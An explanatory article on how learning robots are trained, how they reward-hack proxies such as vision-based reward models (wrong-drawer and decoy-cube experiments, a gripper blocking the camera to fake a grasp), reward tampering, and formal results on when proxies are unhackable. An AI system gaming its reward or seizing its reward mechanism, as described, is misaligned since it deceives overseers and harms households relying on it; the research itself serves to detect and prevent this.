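# Learning robots and the problem of verifying unhackable constraints on their goals

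## How robots learn their tasks, and the case for unhackable constraints

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine learns its behaviour from examples and practice. Older robots followed movements that an engineer had programmed step by step. A learning robot acquires a policy, which is a rule, today usually a large neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. To improve a policy by practice, engineers need a score for each attempt, and the formula or model that supplies the score is called the reward function. A known weakness of this method is that a policy can earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. One proposed remedy is to add constraints, conditions that the robot must satisfy however much reward it would gain by breaking them, and to make those constraints verifiable and impossible to hack.

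### How a laundry-folding robot gets its behaviour

Physical Intelligence has built a laundry-folding robot with two arms mounted at a table. Each arm has a simple gripper and a wrist camera, and a third camera sits between the arms. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the policy was trained.

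The network begins as a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to connect pictures with text. People then steer robot arms by remote control through many tasks while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the operators' commands. Training adjusts the network to predict the next short stretch of commands from the images and the instruction. The recordings for the laundry robot total tens of thousands of hours and come from many kinds of robot. Developers train most VLAs by this kind of imitation, with reinforcement learning as a later refinement, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). A policy trained by imitation can at best match the people it copies, and its errors compound. If the robot lays a sleeve slightly crooked, the shirt is left in a state that no demonstrator produced, and the next prediction is likely to be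 worse.

Reinforcement learning adds practice. The robot attempts the task, each attempt earns a reward, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more. Formally, if r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step, the aim is a policy π that maximises the expected total

J(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T],

where the expectation runs over everything that chance and the policy's own choices might bring about. For the laundry robot Amin and colleagues used a reward simple enough to fit almost any task:

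- 0 at the last step, if the attempt succeeded;
- −C at the last step, if it failed, where C is a large constant;
- −1 at every other step.

A fold that succeeds after 1,000 steps therefore totals −1,000, and one that takes 1,500 steps totals −1,500. If C were 5,000, an attempt that failed after 1,000 steps would total −6,000. So the formula only ranks a quick success above a slow one, and both above failure. Human raters decide what counts as success by watching each attempt and judging it on several measures of quality, which the researchers combine into a single yes or no.

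The score trains the policy indirectly. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the images how many steps remain until success. If a movement brings success nearer than the value function had predicted, it has a positive "advantage". The researchers label every recorded action according to whether its advantage exceeded a threshold for that task, and they train the policy on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input. When they deploy the robot, they set the label to positive. Two rounds of practice on T-shirts and shorts, each with 300 attempts on four robots and no human corrections, raised the number of successful folds per hour by about half. On a harder mix of garments, practice more than doubled the rate and roughly halved the failures.

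In one of their experiments, the policy often folded a certain T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers tightened the definition of success to require a centred, upward-facing collar and ran two more rounds of 600 attempts each. The resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning removed the habit quickly once the reward counted it as a failure, but the same training would not have penalized it if the test had ignored the collar.

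The people who want their laundry folded also care about things that no rater's checklist covers, such as whether the robot stretches the wool or knocks a glass off the table on its way to the basket. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down. Training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective. The two overlap heavily in the laundry case, which is why the robot is useful.

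Human raters are expensive, so developers increasingly use a reward model, a learned network that scores a robot's execution, often from camera images and an instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to grade videos of attempts by their final state, from 1 (no change relevant to the task) to 5 (every requirement met). On 2,831 test episodes, its grades differed from human-verified ones by 0.665 of a grade on average, the smallest error among the 22 models they compared. They then trained a real robot arm with different scorers. On the task of moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the starting policy succeeded in 5% of trials. Training raised that to 75% with human scores, 50% with their reward model, and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics. These figures are rough because each setting had only 20 trials, but the scorers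 ranked in the same order on a second task, opening a drawer. A reward model is a proxy for the human rater, who was already a proxy for the household. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also reports that such a model can score the same robot movement differently when somebody rephrases the instruction.

### Simulation and planning

A walking robot has to keep its balance, unlike one bolted to a table, and would break itself many times while learning. Engineers therefore let it practise in a physics simulator and copy the finished policy onto the hardware, an approach known as simulation-to-hardware training. Lee and colleagues note that most early work on reinforcement learning for robots used this approach, and that practice directly on hardware became common only later.

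Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a company account, describes the large-scale training of a household humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher. The network that handles balance learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. The engineers randomly varied the properties of those environments, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the policy would not depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. A simulator is useful for scoring a robot's behaviour because it can compute exactly where every object is. But it only approximates the real world, and a policy can come to rely on its inaccuracies.

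A robot doing a long job needs some way to decide what to do next. In many systems, a language model or vision-language model plans the steps and other networks control the movement. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes layered designs in which the upper level picks from a set of discrete skills and the lower level turns each one into smooth motion. In the strictest designs, the set of skills is fixed. A planner asked to put the washing away can choose skills such as "open the drawer" or "pick up the shirt" and arrange them in any order, but it cannot create new ones. The laundry robot is less restricted, because its network writes the next sub-task as a short phrase and then generates movements to carry it out.

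### Three places where the goal can lie

People say that such a robot "has the goal" of folding shirts. The phrase can refer to at least three different things.

It may mean the reward used in training, which for the laundry robot is the formula above together with the raters' idea of success. The formula shaped the network, but the robot doesn't compute a reward when it folds a shirt in somebody's home, so deleting the formula after training would not change how it folds.

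It may mean the instructions and rules that the robot receives at run time. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a successor to the laundry robot's policy that can take several instructions at once: the overall task, the current sub-task, an image of how the scene should look a moment from now, a desired speed, and a desired quality on a scale from 1 to 5. A person or a separate planning policy can supply the sub-tasks. The rules can include prohibitions. The company 1X promises buyers of its household humanoid NEO that they can mark rooms the robot must not enter, and it blocks cooking altogether at first, as SMARTmania reported in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. An instruction guides the robot only so far as training has made the network respond to it, and a rule constrains the robot only if the network follows it or another component enforces it.

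Or it may mean what the trained network is disposed to bring about across all the situations it might meet. This is the hardest of the three to inspect, because nobody wrote it down. In the laundry tests, success required the robot to stack the folded item in the top right corner of the table. A network that learned under that rule might be disposed to add shirts to the pile, or equally to put shirts in the top right corner. While the pile stays in that corner, the two dispositions produce identical behaviour and reward, so scoring cannot tell them apart. If the pile were moved to the left, the behaviour would differ. The example is hypothetical, but the general point is well established. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists among the central problems of AI safety that a system may fail to internalise its goals in the intended way even when developers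 specify them correctly.

A claim to have secured a robot's goal is therefore incomplete without saying where in the system the goal is secured. A manufacturer might make the rule against entering the bathroom impossible to edit and still know little about how the network will respond to an unfamiliar doorway.

### Two senses of "hack"

"Hack" has two meanings in this field, and arguments about robots slide between them easily.

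Training searches for behaviour that raises the proxy reward, and it sometimes finds behaviour that scores well but is bad by the true objective. This is called reward hacking, and it involves no intruder and no change to the reward function. For example, a gripper might learn to hold a crumpled shirt at an angle where it looks like a neat rectangle to the camera. "Unhackable" here refers only to this kind of hacking. Roughly, a proxy is unhackable over a stated set of policies when no gain in expected proxy reward within that set can lower the expected true reward.

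In the other sense, someone or something alters the system. For example, an owner edits the list of forbidden rooms, an outsider replaces the network over the internet, or the robot changes its own software. A system is tamper-resistant if an owner, an outsider or the robot itself would find it hard to alter without detection. The two properties are independent. A robot in training will still exploit a badly chosen reward function if an engineer seals it in the most secure chip available, and anyone who can log in can change a flawless rule stored in an unprotected text file.

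The two senses of hacking overlap in one case, reward tampering, where optimisation leads a system to alter its own reward mechanism. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system rewarded through human feedback might maximise its reward by taking control of that mechanism instead of doing what the humans wish.

### The argument in five premises

The case for verified and protected constraints has become more urgent as robots leave the places where engineers could anticipate most of what they would meet. In September 2026 Figure published trials of its humanoid in 30 homes it had never seen. The robot completed 56% of attempts at tidying, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining on human behaviour. Gulf News cautioned in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that these are the company's own figures. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to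 make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argued earlier in the year in the journal *Science Robotics* that efforts to align AI with human values are falling dangerously short in robots.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Robots trained on proxies will sometimes score well in unintended ways.
2. Better proxies alone cannot rule this out.
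3. Constraints can be stated that exclude the serious harms.
4. It can be verified that the robot obeys them.
5. They can be protected from alteration.

Conclusion: such a robot can be trusted to pursue its goals.

Premise 1 is a claim about what optimisation does in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues cite observed cases to support it, and work such as *CriticHack* (2026) examines visual reward models while a robot policy optimises against them.

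Premise 2 makes the further claim that careful reward design will not be enough, which someone could deny while accepting every observed case and blaming it on carelessness. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, a system needs a formal statement of what solving complex problems means if it is to solve them in an open-ended setting, and such statements are difficult to write without a substantial gap between what the designers specified and what they intended.

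Premise 3 narrows the task from describing everything a good robot would do to describing what it must never do. Some prohibitions are easy to make precise, such as "never go past this threshold" and "avoid this region until it is clear", which the University of Edinburgh's *verified neural network training for safe human robot interaction* gives as constraints for a robotic assistant. Others are much harder. A rule that a robot must never take an action that may plausibly harm a human can be specified exactly only once someone has formally defined harm and causation.

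Premise 4 requires evidence that the robot meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a safety specification, a mathematical model of how the robot's actions affect the world, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the robot meets the specification relative to that model. The guarantee may be a proof that covers every input or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Testing alone can give weaker evidence of the same kind. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same.

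Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the fullest proposal for premise 5 in *Provably safe systems*. They describe "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the machine can carry it out. They say this could apply to robots and drones, among other machines. "Meta-contracts" would govern changes to the contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure for amendments, and at the highest level might encode basic human values that every contract has to satisfy. The network that proposes the actions can be as opaque as the laundry robot's, but it would have to submit a proof of safety with each action, and simple, reliable hardware would check the proof.

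On this argument, nobody needs to have found the right reward. The robot can keep maximising an imperfect proxy, and keep finding odd ways to do it, because the constraints rule out the dangerous ways and nobody can remove the constraints. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and say that the checks would hold even if the system that wrote the proofs did not share human aims, since no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

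## Reward hacking in robots

Premise 1 is that robots trained on proxies will sometimes score well in unintended ways. Testing this requires cases where the bad behaviour earned the reward, because robots also fail for other reasons, and the two kinds of failure can look similar on video.

The most common reason a robot fails a task is that it isn't yet able to do it. In the experiments of *CriticHack*, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before any reinforcement learning, about 69% of its attempts opened neither that drawer nor the one above it far enough to count. The arm lacked the skill, and most of these attempts correctly received low scores.

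A robot can also exploit an error in its simulator. Suppose a simulated walker learns to press its foot slightly into the floor, and the software throws the robot forwards when it corrects the overlap. A reward for distance covered would correctly measure the movement in the simulation, but the gait would fail on hardware because the simulated physics was wrong. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward and the physics can both be correct throughout training and the failure appears later, as when a laundry robot keeps putting shirts in the top right corner after somebody has moved the pile.

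In reward hacking, the reward for some behaviour is too high, and training drives the policy towards that behaviour. More training tends to reduce incompetence but make reward hacking worse, so an engineer needs to know which one is causing a robot's failure.

### Two cases from 2017

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind reported a much-cited example in 2017. They trained a simulated gripper using the judgements of people who watched it on video. Instead of grasping the object, the gripper learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from the judges' only viewpoint.

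Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, because random movement almost never produces a stack. They therefore added intermediate rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it. While designing these rewards, they once calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Presumably, flipping the brick raised that point without the arm lifting it.

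Two other reward designs also failed. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way that didn't work for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

All three mistakes were easy to see, since the bricks stayed unstacked. The researchers later trained policies that stacked them from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that rewarding only a finished stack was enough if they started the attempts partway through a successful run. This gives some support to people who blame reward hacking on careless design, and so doubt premise 2, because each mistake was visible and the simpler reward left less to get wrong.

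### Handing the scoring to a model

Few engineers want to go through this for every household task. A language model can instead write the reward as code, working from a description of the task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) points out that most methods of this kind need exact information about the scene, which is often unavailable outside a simulator. An engineer can read the code and look for a wrong reference point, but the reward is still a proxy, and a language model can make the same mistakes that Popov and colleagues made.

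The other alternative is a reward model that works from camera images. It needs examples of failure to learn from, but robot datasets consist largely of successes. Lee and colleagues made artificial failures for their RoboReward models by pairing the video of a success with an instruction it didn't fulfil, or by cutting the video short. Liang and colleagues trained their model, Robometer, on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. It learns partly by comparing two videos and predicting which one better fulfils the instruction. The two videos may be a success and a failure, videos of different tasks, or a video and a copy that runs partly backwards. In training, a video that doesn't match the instruction is labelled as showing zero progress throughout.

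For successful demonstrations, the progress label is the fraction of the video that has elapsed. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) labels its training frames the same way and calls the labels temporal proxies. If the person steering the robot hesitates halfway through, the label keeps rising during the pause. Even measured against these labels, the trained model's estimates were within 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, only 50.58% of the time, up from 41.95% for the same model without the training. Its scores still improved policies in simulation and on four real tasks, so a rough proxy can be useful.

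The errors do damage when they favour a particular behaviour. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a real robot arm's policy with each of the two reward models. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward, in 20 test trials each. They attribute the gap to RoboReward frequently giving its top score when the arm did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. The high score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. This is reward hacking on a physical robot, although the evidence comes from researchers comparing their own model with a rival.

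*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* measures how much reward models' scores depend on the wording of instructions. The benchmark pairs 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, excluding any paraphrase that one of three language models flagged as changing the meaning. It counts the recordings that a reward model scores as a success under one wording and a failure under another. When the paraphrase replaced an action with a description of the desired result, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory scores on 30% of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61%, and the two RoboReward models on 9% and 11%. Larger size and explicit reasoning did not reliably make the general-purpose models more consistent.

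Inconsistent scores alone don't show reward hacking, because a robot in training may only ever receive one wording. But inconsistency did affect which behaviour was chosen when the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average error, those with less consistent scores picked worse attempts.

Lee and colleagues found evidence that a more accurate reward model helps. On three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it. However, *CriticHack* reports reward hacking even in cases where the reward model looked accurate and success went up.

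### Opening the wrong drawer

The main experiment uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations, and it opened the middle drawer by the required 54 mm in 17.2% of 512 simulated attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed to do that and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. The researchers call these wrong-object failures.

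They then fine-tuned the policy over 5,040 attempts per training run. Robometer received eight frames from each attempt and the instruction to open the middle drawer, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward. The researchers counted outcomes using the simulator's exact record of the drawers, which Robometer never received. In control runs, they replaced Robometer's score with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The changes below are percentage-point differences from the starting policy.

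| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, used as Liang and colleagues recommend | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the eight runs on Robometer and the eight controls was 8.3 points, give or take 3.3. The 1.6 points in the control are within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and training method were the same throughout, so the reward must account for the gap.

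The third row uses Liang and colleagues' published scheme for practice on real robots. It penalizes every step, adds the model's progress estimate, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer runs, that threshold would have ended 89% of the wrong-object failures and only 73% of the successes.

The effect carried over to a physical robot. The researchers built a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm. The starting policy pulled the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer rates between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to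 25 points, so its direction is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

Training on Robometer made the robot open the right drawer more often, but it also increased wrong-object failures, so whether the robot got better depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success counts as +1, a wrong-object failure as −k and any other failure as 0, the score in simulation changes by 10.2 − 10.9k points, which is negative once k exceeds about 0.94. On the physical arm, where success rose by 6.7 points and wrong-object failures by 15.8, the change is negative once k exceeds about 0.42. For a kitchen drawer, k may be close to zero, but it could be well above one if the upper drawer holds somebody's medicines and the robot is fetching a spoon.

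### Why the usual checks pass

Robometer separated successes from failures, and success rose during training. Developers commonly check both before they trust a reward model.

The standard measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts Robometer's AUROC was .850, which looks respectable. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone it was .539, barely better than the coin. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures and 352 (83%) were other failures, and Robometer separated successes from the latter with an AUROC of .914. So

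0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 ≈ .850.

The easy failures are so numerous that the overall figure would look good however Robometer scored the wrong drawer.

To test how the instruction affected Robometer's scores, the researchers rescored stored attempts and changed only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged .747, higher than the .602 average for attempts that had opened the top one. Robometer can detect that a drawer opened but cannot reliably match the drawer to the instruction. Its training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but these pairings drew on different tasks across the whole dataset, which probably teaches the model to distinguish drawers from cups better than one drawer from another. *CriticHack* recommends training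 reward models on examples of the same action applied to another object in the same scene.

### The tilt rule

The check on success passes for a different reason, which comes out of a short calculation. Many training methods reward a policy for its score and penalise it for straying from where it started. In the idealised version, training picks the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward for a whole attempt, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β means strong optimisation.

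Write π(τ) for the probability of a particular attempt τ. The quantity to maximise is then the sum over all attempts of π(τ)r(τ) − β·π(τ)·log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)), with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another must bring no gain. That requires r(τ) − β·log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to have the same value for every attempt, and rearranging gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

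The "tilt" multiplies each attempt's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

On the drawer task the starting shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures. Robometer's mean scores for the first two were .64 and .61. The mean over all attempts was .32, which implies about .18 for the other failures. As a simplification, let every attempt score the mean of its class, and set 1/β = 1:

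- success: 0.172 × e^0.64 ≈ 0.326
- wrong-object failure: 0.141 × e^0.61 ≈ 0.260
- other failure: 0.687 × e^0.18 ≈ 0.822

These add up to 1.408, and dividing each by that total gives new shares of about 23%, 18% and 58%. Success and wrong-object failure have both become more common, while fewer attempts achieve nothing. With 1/β = 2, the shares become about 30%, 23% and 47%. The trained policies' actual final shares were about 27%, 25% and 48%.

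When optimisation begins, an outcome's share of attempts grows at a proportional rate equal to its mean reward minus the mean reward of all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above average, even if success scores higher. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures score .61 against an average of .32 for all attempts, so their share grows even though Robometer ranks them just below success.

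The researchers' own calculation used the individual scores of all 512 starting attempts and set β to match the increase in reward from training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failure by 7.2. In the eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Some discrepancy is expected because the tilt can only reweight what the starting policy already does, while training also produces new behaviour.

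Under strong optimisation, average scores no longer determine which outcomes become more common, because the factor exp(r/β) favours the attempts with the very highest scores. If those are wrong-object failures, they eventually replace the successes too. This happened in an experiment that froze the policy and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns to start the policy from. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer would notice that, but could more easily miss the milder case, in which successes and wrong-object failures both rise.

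The rule also suggests that the problem should fade as the policy improves, provided Robometer scores successes higher than wrong-object failures. Suppose a better policy succeeded in 85% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 10% and failed in some other way in 5%, with the same mean scores for each class. The overall mean would be about .614, slightly above the .61 for wrong-object failures, so mild optimisation would no longer increase them. But for a second starting policy, on a different drawer layout, Robometer gave wrong-object failures .70 and successes .63, so the average would not rise above .70 however competent the policy became.

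### Predicting the hack before training

Because the rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, it can be tested in advance. The researchers tested it on a second simulated task, in which the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lies nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore takes the place of stacking the red cube, so the relevant comparison is between the mean scores of those two outcomes.

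The reward model Robometer scored stacks from one of the two positions higher, whichever cube the arm had stacked. When a decoy of nearly the same red as the correct cube was in that position, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of .67 and right ones .55, so the researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks. They rose from 20% to 69%, whereas training on the simulator's record of success eliminated them. The researchers predicted no increase for two other arrangements, one with the cubes swapped and one that mixed near-red and blue decoys. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero in both, and success rose to 88% and 84%. The reward model and starting policy were the same in all three cases, so the different results came from the arrangement of the cubes. Testing only the swapped arrangement would have suggested, wrongly, that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

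*CriticHack* turns the rule into a check. A developer runs the starting policy once and labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. The developer then scores all the attempts with the candidate reward and rejects the reward if wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with. The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, so on a real robot a person could do the labelling by watching videos. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies in which the researchers fine-tuned the whole policy, and in seven of those they made the prediction before training.

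This is good evidence for the rule, though it all comes from one team and two tasks. The check also only catches failures that somebody has thought of. The researchers knew to look for attempts that opened the wrong drawer. A developer who had not thought of cracked handles would count an attempt as a success if it opened the right drawer but cracked the handle.

### A repair that needs a simulator

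A wrong-object failure scores well because something visibly moved. The researchers' fix removes that movement from the frames before Robometer scores them. After each simulated attempt, the software restores the scene at each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again. It leaves the robot and the named object as they were. If the robot pulled the upper drawer, the new frames show its arm beside a drawer that never moved. The mean score of such attempts drops from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while the score for successes hardly changes, at .61.

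With policies trained on these re-rendered scores, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, nearly the same changes as with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, the repaired policies pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the unrepaired ones. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects.

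Simpler repairs failed. Gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. Training that withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. A safety engineer might write a similar rule, but a constraint that sounds obvious can rule out nearly all the desired behaviour. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

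The re-rendering works only where software holds a complete, editable copy of the scene. Nobody can edit a video of a real attempt in the same way, so a robot that practises in a house cannot use the method directly. Re-rendering also makes the reward ignore anything that happens to objects the task doesn't name. If the arm knocks a glass off the cabinet on its way to the middle drawer, the software puts the glass back before scoring. This removes the robot's incentive to move the wrong object without giving it a reason to leave that object alone.

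### How common it is

Premise 1 is only that reward hacking sometimes happens, and the drawer and stacking results are enough to show this for current reward models, both on hardware and in simulation. How often it happens is much less clear. In the experiments with the small selector, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs. The proportion varied with the pairing of task and reward. The increase appeared in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. The researchers picked tasks that require telling similar objects apart, a known weakness of vision-language models, so the proportion would not apply to household work in general.

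The hardware results come from single arms doing short jobs under supervision. None of these studies covers a robot that kept learning in a customer's home, where nobody records exactly what state the drawers are in. A company would probably track how often its robots complete their tasks, but a completion rate, such as the 56% Figure published for its 30 homes, can't be used to tell whether the remaining attempts left the house untouched or did the right thing to the wrong object.

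## When an objective is unhackable

The drawer experiments leave room to doubt premise 2, the claim that better proxies alone cannot rule out reward hacking. Training on the simulator's own measure barely increased wrong-object failures, so perhaps a good enough proxy would end the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked how good a proxy has to be before increasing proxy reward carries no risk of reducing true reward. They found that if the robot can adjust its behaviour even slightly, a useful proxy meets this standard only if it ranks all the robot's possible policies exactly as the true objective does.

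### Opposite rankings

The definition compares policies two at a time. Write J_proxy(π) for the expected total proxy reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) for its expected total true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π in the set to another policy π′ in the set would increase the proxy reward but decrease the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

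Skalse and colleagues defined unhackability without assuming anything about the order in which training tries out policies, because reinforcement learning is erratic and can jump to new behaviour without warning. They mention a simulated runner that discovered cartwheels and improved so much that it broke the simulator.

A proxy can be unhackable even if it gives two policies the same score when one is truly better, or different scores when they are equally good. Two kinds of proxy are therefore always unhackable. The first, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, gives every policy the same score and is useless for training. The second is equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it puts all the policies in the same order, but a designer who could write it down would already have specified the goal correctly. The remaining question is whether any useful proxy lies between these extremes.

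### The cleaning robot

The paper's example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a fixed choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and the reward is the sum of the values of the cleaned rooms. The table lists the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True values | Proxy values | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | Unhackable | A higher proxy score never goes with fewer clean rooms |
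| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Hackable | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together, 1 to 0, but is worth 1 against 2 |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | Unhackable | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Hackable | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, 2 to 1, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

The proxy in the top row is unhackable even though its designer forgot the kitchen. Choices with a proxy score of 0 are truly worth 0 or 1, those with a score of 1 are worth 1 or 2, and those with a score of 2 are worth 2 or 3. The worst choice at each level is as good as the best choice one level down, so a higher proxy score never means a lower true value. This no longer holds if the designer also forgets the bedroom. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as, taken together, they don't matter more than any single thing the proxy includes.

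### Letting the robot randomise

Learned policies usually involve chance. A policy's behaviour has to vary during training to reveal what works, and the drawer-opening arm began every movement from random noise. Suppose the cleaning robot can clean each room with some probability. Its expected reward is the sum of each room's value times the probability of cleaning that room.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] was safe when the robot could make only fixed choices, but it becomes hackable once the robot can randomize. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. A policy that cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second doubles the proxy reward but lowers the true reward by 0.5.

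The other safe pair, in the table's third row, also fails. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 2, whereas always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom one time in five scores 1.2 but is worth only 1.3.

Both failures occur because the robot can shift probability between rooms in a way that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], the robot can raise the attic's probability by ε and cut the kitchen's by 2ε. The proxy reward then rises by ε and the true reward falls by ε. This is possible however small ε is, starting from any policy that allows both changes.

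Some such trade exists for almost every proxy. Treat the proxy values as an arrow v and the true values as an arrow w, with lengths |v| and |w| and an angle θ between them. Now change the room probabilities in the direction v/|v| − w/|w|. Per unit of change,

- the proxy reward changes by |v|(1 − cos θ), and
- the true reward changes by −|w|(1 − cos θ).

The proxy value rises while the household becomes worse off, unless θ is zero, which happens only if the proxy values are the true values multiplied by a positive constant.

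### Why the result covers longer tasks

A real chore takes many steps, and the reward depends on what the robot does in each situation it reaches. For a policy π, let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less by a factor γ per step. These numbers are the policy's visit counts. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, then

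J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a).

This has the same form as the cleaning robot's reward, with visit counts in place of room probabilities. For a given reward function, J is linear in the visit counts, so doubling a change in the counts doubles the change in expected reward.

But a robot doesn't set its visit counts directly. If it turns left at a doorway a little more often, it changes the counts for everything beyond. Skalse and colleagues therefore proved, as a lemma, that if a set of policies is open, the visit counts of those policies can vary a little in every direction that the environment allows. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities.

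Their Theorem 1 follows: *if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.*

To see why, suppose a policy lies inside the open set. Because J is linear, the visit counts that give the same true reward as this policy form a flat surface, and so do those that give the same proxy reward. If the two surfaces tilt differently, some nearby policy is better under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore share a surface. Since J is linear, all other surfaces of equal reward are parallel to this one, so the two rewards have the same ties across the whole set. Because they are unhackable, they also rank the policies in the same order.

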